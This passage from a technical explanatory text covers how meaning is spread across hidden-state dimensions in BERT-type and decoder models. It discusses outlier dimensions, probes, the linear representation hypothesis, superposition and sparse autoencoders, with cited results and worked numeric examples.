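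Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 dimensions, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions made up 48% of all top-ten entries. The illusion remained when the researchers left those questions out. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 27 patterns in 30 lists while another found 23 in 40.

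### Words that follow a dimension everywhere

The same study found some directions with a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if it becomes more common along a direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only in the region one dataset occupies, and a local concept is a cluster with no direction along which it becomes more common.

To test for global concepts, researchers sorted the sentences in a collection by their value in one dimension, split the list into five equal groups and counted how often a given word appeared in each. Five counts can come in 120 orders, and only two of these rise or fall at every step, so a steady trend would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. Among all pairs of 915 common words and 768 dimensions, 23% to 30% had a steady trend within a single collection. Only 1.9% had one in all four collections, and 1.6% had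 one in the same direction each time.

That 1.6% is still far above the rate expected by chance, about one pair in a hundred million if the orders are random and independent, so BERT does have some global directions. But the average dimension had a consistent trend for about 15 of the 915 words, and the word "can" had one along 120 dimensions. Some of the 15 words may share a property, as "was" and "were" share the past tense. Even so, the counts don't suggest a one-to-one match between dimensions and concepts. A dimension that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic.

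A trained head's weight vector is also a direction, so reading only its highest-scoring texts from one collection can be just as misleading. It helps to use several collections and to read texts with middling scores too. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a unit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI decoder, that had almost 50 times as many examples of its main behaviour as of a second one. A reader could easily have missed the second. The unit was an entry inside a feed-forward step, not a dimension of the hidden state, but rare behaviours could be just as easy to miss in a dimension.

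### Outlier dimensions

A few dimensions can be picked out from the model's weights, without examining any texts. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identifies two in BERT-base, numbers 308 and 381 counting from zero. In at least half of the layers, their gain and shift in the layer's final normalisation are both at least three standard deviations from the average.

The researchers switched these dimensions off by setting their gains and shifts to zero in all 12 layers. This changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The table shows the effect on accuracy in percentage points.

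| Dimensions switched off | SST-2 (tone) | MultiNLI (logical relation) |
|---|---|---|
| 308, after fine-tuning | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 381, after fine-tuning | −3.4 | −13.7 |
| Both, after fine-tuning | −20.8 | −27.9 |
| Two random others, after fine-tuning | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Both, before fine-tuning | −1.7 | −1.4 |

The fine-tuned model depends heavily on the two outlier dimensions, but BERT can learn both tasks almost as well without them, so judging tone doesn't require these particular dimensions. The large drop may occur because the rest of the network has adapted to their usual values.

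Layer normalisation could cause this. Suppose 767 entries are 1 or −1 and one entry is 30. The standard deviation is then about 1.47, and the model divides every entry by it. Setting the large entry to zero lowers the standard deviation to about 1, so all the other entries come out 47% larger. Kovaleva and colleagues didn't test this mechanism.

They also noticed that the BERT-base versions from Google and Hugging Face have outliers in different positions, and that some are positive in one version and negative in the other. This fits Singh's point that training with Adam favours no particular position or sign.

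### Classifying texts with one dimension

*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) includes tests of DistilBERT and defines an outlier as a dimension whose variance is at least five times the average. A large value alone doesn't make a dimension an outlier. A dimension that is 10 for every text has no variance, and a linear head can cancel its contribution with the bias.

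DistilBERT had three outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and about 25 across the fine-tuned versions. The four most common outliers in fine-tuned BERT were also the four most common in DistilBERT, as one would expect since DistilBERT was initialized with layers copied from BERT.

The researchers then tried to replace the whole classifier with a cut-off on a single dimension of the last layer's sentence vector. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks with four random seeds. DistilBERT's average accuracies were:

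| Task | Full model | Highest-variance dimension | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 90.14% | 54.39% | 89.42% |
| QNLI (does the passage answer the question?) | 86.48% | 66.12% | 82.65% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 89.12% | 71.70% | 81.29% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 81.56% | 75.06% | 74.08% |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 55.14% | 52.44% | 55.69% |

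On SST-2, the highest-variance dimension is barely better than guessing, but another dimension is almost as accurate as the full model. That dimension is also in the top 1% by variance. Picking the best of 768 results flatters it a little, but luck can't explain 89%. The results for MRPC and RTE say less. Always guessing the more common class gives 68.38% on MRPC, and even the full model is poor at RTE. (The "best" MRPC dimension scores lower than the highest-variance one, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged over seeds.)

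Other models gave different results. In GPT-2, the highest-variance dimension alone reached 91.69% on SST-2, compared with 91.77% for the full model. In BERT, the highest-variance dimension reached only 69.69% on QNLI, but the fifth-highest reached 89.66%, close to the full model's 90.11%. Rudman and colleagues warn against generalising from one model to another.

A single entry can classify reviews about as well as all 768 because fine-tuning for two classes pushes their vectors apart roughly along one direction. Any dimension with a large enough share of that movement will separate the classes by itself. Suppose a dimension has averages of 1 and −1 for favourable and unfavourable reviews, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. If the values follow a normal distribution, a cut-off at 0 is right 98% of the time. With averages of 0.1 and −0.1 and the same standard deviation, it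 is right only 58% of the time.

The gap between the classes also adds to a dimension's variance. The first dimension has a total variance of 1.25 and the second has 0.26, although the spread within each class is the same. This probably explains part of the strong correlation that Rudman and colleagues found between a dimension's variance and its accuracy, and the new outliers that appear during fine-tuning. DistilBERT's highest-variance dimension on SST-2 must vary mostly for some other reason, or in a way that a single cut-off can't use.

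A fine-tuned DistilBERT can have a dimension that works as a "favourable" entry for film reviews, but that name would apply only to that fine-tuned version. Many of the same outlier dimensions recur after training on different tasks, so a dimension that separates praise from criticism in one version may separate matching from non-matching questions in another.

### Do outliers harm or help?

Rudman and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about whether outlier dimensions are a defect. Timkey and van Schijndel argued in 2021 that these dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions, and that removing them brings the similarity between vectors closer to human judgements. Others found that removing them greatly reduces accuracy, for example in BERT.

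Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things. Outliers make the vectors anisotropic, meaning that they vary more in some directions than in others. If one entry is large for every text, the cosine between any two vectors is close to 1, as with the earlier reviews (10, 1) and (10, −1). Without the first entry, their cosine is −1. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing the outliers made BERT's vectors relatively uniform.

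Leaving a dimension out of a cosine changes only the comparison, while setting it to zero inside the network changes the input to every later layer. An outlier dimension can therefore distort a similarity measure and still be necessary for the model to work. A linear head is less affected than a cosine because it can give a large entry a small weight. In separate work, Rudman and Eickhoff found that encouraging more variance in the outliers improved fine-tuned models.

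Outliers seem to come partly from word frequency. According to Rudman and colleagues, common tokens have much larger values in these dimensions than rare ones. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025) studied what outliers do in the last layer of eight decoders. They defined an outlier by its typical size, not its variance, and found 4 to 38 in each model.

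In Pythia-12B, setting the 36 outlier dimensions to zero lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only the outliers left, the model predicted 195 different tokens, mostly very common ones such as "the". The outliers therefore push this model towards common words, and the other dimensions can outweigh them when a rarer word fits. In OPT-13B, removing the outliers made almost no difference.

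BERT may work differently. Macocco and colleagues note that Puccetti and colleagues (2022) found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted common words more often after its outlier dimensions were removed. The two studies also defined outliers differently. The [CLS] token is the same in every text, so its own frequency can't explain differences between texts. An outlier at that position could still reflect how common the text's words are, if attention carries that information there.

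### How many dimensions does a property need?

Experiments can also test small subsets of the 768 dimensions. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a method that trains a linear probe to predict a property and ranks dimensions by the size of their weights. A second probe, trained on only the top few dimensions, can then measure how well they predict the property.

More recent work on BERT finds that a few dimensions often suffice. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) had a language model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of several properties. The sentences in each pair differ in one respect, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". Karwa and Singh averaged BERT's last-layer token states and scored each dimension on how much it differed within the pairs, how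 much information it gave about the property, and how large its weight was in a linear classifier.

For most properties, the top-ranked dimensions, fewer than 12 of them, were enough to reach at least 95% of the accuracy obtained with all 768. Factuality ("The car is red" against "The car could be red") took four dimensions, and definiteness ("the bird" against "a bird") took 25. The 100 lowest-ranked dimensions gave 54% accuracy on definiteness, little better than guessing, so the information is spread very unevenly across dimensions.

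But the same dimensions can carry information about more than one property. The top 25 for negation also distinguished pairs like "She passed the exam" and "She failed the exam" 89.5% of the time. This makes sense because both properties involve reversing a statement. The top dimensions for intensifiers, as in "surprisingly easy", also predicted definiteness with 84% accuracy, which is harder to explain by meaning. Ordinary texts differ in many ways at once, so classifying them may take more dimensions than classifying these controlled pairs.

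*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined the [CLS] states of fine-tuned classifiers, including BERT and DistilBERT. It called a dimension salient for a class if the dimension's average absolute value was high for texts in that class. The same dimensions were often salient for several classes. This measure exaggerates the overlap, because a dimension that has a large absolute value for every text counts as salient for every class.

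In their more informative test, they zeroed the half of BERT's dimensions most salient for one class. On news articles in four categories, accuracy for that class fell from 94.8% to 67.7%, while accuracy for the others rose slightly. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, accuracy for the chosen class fell by only 2.8 points, although the model's average confidence in it fell from 99% to about 21%. The information is thus quite redundant, and the remaining half of the dimensions is often enough to pick the right class. Haider and colleagues report similar redundancy in fine-tuned DistilBERT.

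One proposal is to give a meaning to a range of values instead of a whole dimension. For example, values around 0.5 might indicate sports news and values around 2 business news. Setting a dimension to zero only when its value was within the chosen class's usual range lowered confidence in the other news categories by 0.9 points instead of 7.4. The ranges still overlap, and they come from a single dataset. A range that indicates business among four kinds of news could indicate something else in film reviews, just as the apparent meaning of dimension 221 changed between collections.

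### Readable dimensions and used dimensions

As mentioned earlier, a probe can pick up information that the model itself doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this with a multilingual version of BERT, using the vectors of words rather than [CLS]. They compared three ways of ranking dimensions for a grammatical property such as tense:

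- by the size of their weights in a linear probe
- by adding whichever dimension most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed values
- by the difference between the average values for each label, without any probe

For small sets of dimensions, the second ranking was best for reading the property. To see which dimensions the model used, Antverg and Belinkov moved the top-ranked ones towards their average for another label, such as past tense for a present-tense verb. They then checked whether the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the share of predictions that changed this way when they altered the last layer, with the number of dimensions moved in brackets.

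| Property | Probe weights | Normal-distribution probe | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The ranking that worked best for reading from a few dimensions worked worst for changing the model's output. Ranking dimensions by the difference of averages required changing the fewest dimensions and usually had the largest effect on the output. This fits the earlier point that a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise.

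The effect also depends on the type of intervention. Shifting the values of 50 dimensions in layer 2 changed the gender of 37% of the Spanish words, but setting the same 50 to zero changed none. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 dimensions in that layer could be set to zero without affecting the output. The model may therefore still use a dimension even if setting it to zero has no effect.

With a linear head, the contributions to the score show which dimensions the head uses, but a separate probe trained to explain the head can pick out dimensions the head barely uses. For example, a probe for politeness might find ten informative dimensions that contribute almost nothing to a quality score. Antverg and Belinkov also found that a strong probe with randomly chosen dimensions sometimes beat a weaker probe with its own top-ranked ones, so a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone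 has chosen the dimensions.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known example of a single unit with a clear meaning comes from a recurrent network, which, unlike DistilBERT, reads text one step at a time and updates a stored state. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained the network only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they fitted a linear classifier to its 4,096 units, they found one unit that tracked sentiment.

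A cut-off on this unit classified the tone of IMDb film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. The unit's values formed two separate groups, one for favourable and one for unfavourable reviews. The network learned this separation without labels, and the researchers used labels only to find the unit and set the cut-off. By contrast, the accuracy of DistilBERT's best single dimension on SST-2 was measured after the model had been fine-tuned on that task.

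When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1, the network generated favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it generated unfavourable ones, though some of these included favourable sentences. This is much stronger evidence than a list of top sentences because it shows that the unit controlled the tone of the generated text.

The network's design and training data may both have helped produce this unit. Recurrent networks of this type update their state partly by multiplying matching entries, which gives single units a special role that DistilBERT's attention and feed-forward steps don't give to entries of the hidden state. The network's training text was all product reviews, where tone affects nearly every sentence. Tests of the unit used reviews too, so they don't show what it would respond to in news or fiction. DistilBERT's training text was much more varied, and nobody has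 found a comparable dimension in it before fine-tuning.

Some units in transformers also have clear meanings. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an attempt to explain GPT-2's feed-forward units in words. The explanations predicted activity well for more than 1,000 units, with a correlation of at least 0.8. They did not for the vast majority, partly because many units respond to several concepts or to nothing that people have a word for.

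## Directions and sparse features as units of meaning

Since single dimensions rarely have one meaning of their own, directions are a natural next candidate for a unit of meaning.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers call the idea that models represent properties as directions the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given by Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, each concept has a direction, and the further a vector lies along it, the more strongly the text expresses the concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states a stricter version, in which the hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

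h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Neither version follows from the success of a linear probe. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that classes can be linearly separable even if the property has no consistent direction. For example, suppose unfavourable reviews of films and books both have the vector (−1, 0), favourable film reviews have (1, 3) and favourable book reviews have (1, −3). The sign of the first entry always shows whether a review is favourable, but the change from unfavourable to favourable is (2, 3) for films and (2, −3) for books. Adding the film change to an unfavourable book review gives (1, 3), the vector of a favourable film review.

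A linear head needs only linear separability. Calling a direction "favourable", or moving along it to change a verdict, also requires the direction to be consistent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), whether linear structure appears depends on the model, the dataset and the property. Linear structure therefore has to be tested for case by case.

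### How to find a direction

The simplest method takes the average vector of texts that have the property and subtracts the average vector of texts that don't:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Topic, length and style cancel out if they are the same on average in both groups. If the favourable reviews are mostly about films and the unfavourable ones mostly about restaurants, v mixes tone with topic. Matched examples reduce this mixing. *From Stories to Features* (2026) used pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, to find directions for 1,036 concepts.

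Another method is to train a linear probe and scale its weight vector to length 1. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to find directions between pairs of emotions in Llama-3-70B, a decoder. The two methods can give quite different directions, because a probe's weights also cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues compute a pattern from the weights that shows how the vectors change with the score. For two classes and a least-squares head without a penalty, v is proportional to this pattern.

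### Sentiment as a direction

Lyngbaek and colleagues tested the mean difference on a multilingual text encoder with 278 million parameters, which averages its token vectors and was trained to compare sentences. They computed the direction v from only 204 positive and 168 negative sentences from hymns, fairy tales, prose and poetry in English and Danish. They then scaled v to length 1 and scored each new sentence as v·h, which is a linear head without a bias.

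The projection's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for the best fine-tuned classifier tested. The gap was largest on poetry, where the correlations were 0.70 and 0.58. The classifiers' scores clustered around negative, neutral and positive, while the projection gave a continuous range. The projection also ranked moderate sentences, although the direction was built only from strongly positive and negative ones. The comparison somewhat favours the projection, because the sentences used to build the direction came from the same collection as the test sentences.

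In decoders, directions found without any sentiment labels also carry sentiment. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They averaged the token states in a middle layer over texts labelled with each of eight emotions, such as joy or anger. Each emotion's direction was its average minus the mean of the other seven. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. They then trained a logistic regression to predict sentiment from a text's eight readings along these directions.

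| Input to the probe | SST-2, 0.5B | SST-2, 3B | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion readings | 81.88% | 79.13% | 88.66% | 90.70% |
| Random seven-dimensional subspace | 63.08% | 62.00% | 53.11% | 54.22% |
| Full hidden state | 89.11% | 91.28% | 91.70% | 93.46% |

On film-review sentences, a probe that used only seven emotion directions from the smaller model's 896-dimensional state achieved about four fifths of the full state's advantage over guessing. The full state still scored seven points higher, so the emotion directions do not capture everything a probe can use.

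Khan and colleagues also compared the direction from negative to positive emotions with the direction from unfavourable to favourable film-review sentences. In the smaller model, the cosine between them was only 0.04. A single direction accounted for 99.7% of the variance among emotionally neutral texts, and removing it from the emotion directions raised the cosine to 0.60. Probe accuracy hardly changed, at 81.77%. The low cosine therefore came mostly from one large component that had little to do with sentiment.

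*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) measures sentiment along a single direction. For each of nine emotional categories, including neutral, Radwan averaged the final-token states of about 50 short texts, then took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Llama-3-8B, a favourable film-review sentence scored higher along this direction than an unfavourable one in 77% of pairs, compared with 83% for a probe trained on 6,920 labels. The same method performed at or near chance in seven tests on categorical concepts, such as classes of object, so sentiment may be unusually easy to represent on one scale.

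### What one sentiment direction leaves out

A single direction doesn't fully describe even sentiment. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 3,536 texts about 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one event, for instance, a restaurant changes a reservation time and either explains the change clearly or doesn't. GPT-4o wrote each outcome in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as children and specialists. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the bad outcome's vector from the good outcome's vector.

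In the decoder models Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference for each group of tones or audiences was closely aligned with a shared sentiment direction, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. For individual pairs, however, this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference, so removing it left 83% to 91% of the length.

These numbers are compatible because averaging cancels differences between pairs. If the change is (1, 2) in formal texts and (1, −2) in casual ones, the average of the two is (1, 0), the shared direction. Removing the first entry from either change still leaves a vector of length 2, which is 89% of the original length of 2.24.

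The remainder predicted the tone and audience of new pairs better than shuffled labels did, so it was not just noise. Adding its tone components to Llama's hidden states as it generated text moved the text towards the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, while the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs. One direction can still be enough for a linear head, but a good sentiment score does not mean that w describes everything that changes between praise and criticism.

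### Superposition

In the earlier table of four reviews, each dimension mixed the verdict with the kind of work, but rotating the axes would have given each feature its own dimension. No rotation can do this if there are more features than dimensions. A model can still store the extra features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. For example, cooking could have the direction (1, 0), football (−0.5, 0.87) and tax (−0.5, −0.87). The table shows the hidden state for different topics and its dot product with each direction.

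| Topics present | Hidden state | Cooking | Football | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Football | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tax | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cooking and football | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text has one topic, replacing the negative readings with 0 recovers the topic exactly. When it has two, the readings for both are too low, and when it has all three, the vector is the same as for a text with none. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once. The interference is milder in 768 dimensions, where two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

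Both dimensions in the example are polysemantic. Dimension 1 is high for cooking and low for football and tax, and dimension 2 is high for football and low for tax. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, consider superposition the likely reason so many units in language models are hard to explain.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover such overlapping directions without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions dⱼ, usually many more than the hidden state has dimensions, and expresses each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. The dictionary entries are usually called features too, but "sparse features" avoids confusion with properties of the text.

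First, the encoder part computes a strength for each sparse feature, using learned weights rⱼ and a learned constant aⱼ:

zⱼ = ReLU(rⱼ·h + aⱼ)

The decoder part then rebuilds the hidden state from the strengths, with another learned constant c:

ĥ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

If the three topic directions serve as both dictionary and encoder weights, all constants are zero, and h = (0.8, 0.1), then the strengths are (0.8, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). The squared error is 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 the total loss is 0.09. The strengths (1.8, 1, 1) would give the same reconstruction, because the three directions add up to zero, but the loss would be 0.39, so the penalty favors the description with one topic over the one with three.

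The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. In this example, lowering the first strength from 0.8 to 0.75 reduces the loss to 0.0875, even though it makes the reconstruction worse. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input. In either version, training usually fixes the length of every dⱼ. Otherwise, in the version with a penalty, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

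The autoencoder's sparse features come without names, so people or language models describe each feature after reading texts in which it is strong. Even random directions can produce convincing lists of top texts, so each description needs testing on other texts. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had a language model use each description to predict how strong the feature would be in 50 documents, then measured the rank correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

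### Rewriting a linear head

A linear head can be expressed in terms of sparse features without retraining it. Let e = h − ĥ be the reconstruction error. Substituting h = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + e into the head's formula gives

s = w·h + b = Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + (w·c + b) + w·e

The number w·dⱼ is the effect of one unit of sparse feature j on the score. With a fixed w, this number is the same for every text, and only the feature strengths vary. With DistilBERT's standard head, w is the effective weight vector w(h), so w·dⱼ can also vary between texts. Most strengths are zero, so the sum has a handful of terms instead of 768. Rotating the axes changes the weight on dimension 412 but not w·dⱼ, because dⱼ rotates with them.

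Leaving out the last term gives the approximation

w·h ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·c

This approximation can be poor even when the reconstruction is good. In the example with h = (0.8, 0.1), the error is e = (0, 0.1), which is only 1.5% of the squared length of h. If the head's weights are (0.5, 2), the true score is 0.6, but the sparse features contribute only 0.4. The error contributes the remaining third because the head has a large weight on the small component that the autoencoder left out. One should therefore compare the two sides of the approximation on many texts before using it to explain a quality score.

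The error e matters less when calculating how an edit would change the score. Switching off sparse feature j while keeping e gives the new vector h − zⱼdⱼ, and the score falls by exactly zⱼ(w·dⱼ). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, recommends keeping the error because replacing h with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of losing e.

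### Sparse features in text classifiers

Most research on sparse autoencoders studies decoder language models, but *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies one to a BERT-base model that sorts news articles into four categories. The autoencoder represents each token's 768 numbers using 8 of 6,144 sparse features. For each feature, the paper's software counts how many of the articles that activate it the model assigned to each category, and how often the model was wrong. One feature responds to sports statistics and is associated with correct "sports" predictions.

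Five doctoral students who tried the software found it useful, but some of the sparse features had no clear meaning or didn't respond as expected to the students' own test sentences. The features were hard to interpret partly because the software showed only a few words around the strongest token, while BERT's state for that token depends on the whole article. The counts show only which features accompany a prediction, and a feature can be common in sports articles without affecting the classifier.

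For a [CLS] readout, the autoencoder can be trained on [CLS] states alone. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) proposes this for BERT-type encoders and trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the original model's decisions from a subset of the sparse features. This concentrates the relevant information in that subset, but the features are then partly a product of the new training and may not match the properties the original classifier used.

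When a passage is represented by the average of its token vectors, it seems to help to average them before encoding them with a sparse autoencoder. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained autoencoders on the states of a Qwen3.5 decoder, either one token at a time or averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. In random samples of 1,000 sparse features, 34.8% of those from averaged states responded to a general concept rather than just a particular word or punctuation mark, compared with 17.2% of those from single tokens.

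Dugan and colleagues built a complete classifier from sparse features. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a decoder, to detect text written by AI, and trained autoencoders on its hidden states. They kept only the sparse features whose descriptions predicted their strength with a correlation of at least 0.7, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They did the same with Gemma before fine-tuning. The table gives F1 scores on texts like the training data and on a test set from different sources.

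| Classifier | Similar texts | Different texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Described features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Described features of original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Hand-designed linguistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 |

The described features reproduced almost all of the detector's accuracy, as well as its failure on unfamiliar texts. The original model's features did much better on those texts, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning can distort useful features. However, the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe on the original Gemma, so the improvement may come from not fine-tuning the model rather than from the sparse features.

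### Objections to sparse features, and replies

Autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *ClasSAE* (2026). This is evidence against treating sparse features as the model's own units, because retraining should find those again. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, since a larger one may split "sport" into "football" and "tennis".

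The sparsity penalty can also distort the features. Suppose a text about algebra has the vector (1, 1), where the first entry stands for mathematics in general and the second for algebra. Describing it with both directions takes a total strength of 2, but a single direction pointing at (1, 1) takes only 1.41. Training therefore favours an "algebra" feature that includes mathematics, and the "mathematics" feature stays at zero for this text. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of this, a strength of zero does not prove that a property is absent.

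They also report that, in several tests, autoencoders trained on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real language models. A high score can therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network learned.

One response is to train several autoencoders and rely only on sparse features that recur across them, although recurrence doesn't prove that a description is right. A unique dictionary may also be too much to expect. Two dictionaries that both reconstruct h accurately can split the same score into different sums, and either may be useful for finding a shortcut.

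A more practical objection is that simpler methods predict equally well. According to Dugan and colleagues, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that linear classifiers on sparse features are only about as accurate as ordinary linear probes. Some earlier studies had found an advantage for sparse features, which Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute partly to weak baselines. They also describe a test in which Llama-3.1-8B was made to answer in a chosen language. Mean differences between hidden states scored 84.5, and mean differences between sparse features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

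The usual defence of sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest properties nobody thought to label, and that this matters more than their accuracy. A probe for length or formatting requires someone to suspect that property first. A sensible procedure for a quality score would be to look for suspicious sparse features, then collect labelled texts and test each suspicion with a probe.

Sparse features with more accurate descriptions do not necessarily make better predictors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept extremely large entries of the hidden states out of the autoencoders. In the decoder Pythia-1.4B, this raised the score for how well descriptions predict feature activity from 0.55 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, but the scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of probes on 20 sparse features changed by less than one percentage point on average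 across SST-2 and three other tasks.

Some descriptions that look right fail on new texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new passages resembling those that activated each sparse feature they tested in Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with excellent interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83% for real examples, so the quality of the passages doesn't explain the failures.

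These 82 features are only 6% of the total, so most of the descriptions held up. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that needed long contexts, which made the test easier. Larger dictionaries also did worse on average. Dugan and colleagues filtered features by their performance on new texts, which is a partial remedy but can discard useful information. After filtering, the F1 of their classifier built from Gemma's standard, publicly available autoencoders fell from 88.9 to 80.9 on the different texts.

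In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining networks to research likely to help safety work within 18 months.

### Removing a direction or moving along it

One way to test whether a model uses a direction is to remove it from the hidden state and see what happens to the output. If v has length 1, the vector without it is

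h′ = h − (v·h)v

For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the reading h · v is 2. Subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. Another option is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction, h′ = h + αv, and checking whether the output changes as expected.

When a linear head reads DistilBERT's last layer, no experiment is needed to find the effect of removing or adding a direction. Removing the unit vector v from the [CLS] vector h changes the score by −(v·h)(v·w), where w is the head's weight vector, and adding αv changes it by α(v·w). If v is perpendicular to w, neither change affects the score. Experiments are informative at earlier layers, because the attention and feed-forward steps that follow may or may not turn the direction into one that affects the score.

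Radwan removed the emotion-based direction from every layer and token of three decoders. Accuracy on SST-2 fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which left Qwen3-8B at about chance level. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. Adding the emotion-based direction changed the tone of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen models, so the effects of removal and steering don't always match.

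Removing random directions can be too weak a control for removing a meaningful one. Hidden states vary much more along some directions than others, so removing the meaningful direction may simply change the vector more. When Khan and colleagues removed their seven-dimensional emotion subspace from Qwen2.5-0.5B's hidden states, accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 for random subspaces of the same size. But the emotion subspace also accounted for six times as much of the states' squared length. When they weakened the removal so that it changed the states only as much as removing a random subspace did, the extra loss was 2.4 points.

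On SST-2, the extra loss was only 0.7 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So although a probe could predict sentiment from these seven dimensions with 82% accuracy, there is little evidence that the model depended on them to classify the same kind of sentence.

The same operation can test a single sparse feature by subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the hidden state. Liu and Deng selected features of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose directions pointed towards a coherent group of output words, such as "cold" and "frozen". In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off one of these features changed the score of its main word more than switching off a comparable feature without such a group. About a quarter of the sparse features in the two Gemma models they studied had such a group. Many features may therefore do something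 that a topic label doesn't capture.

### What erasure found in BERT

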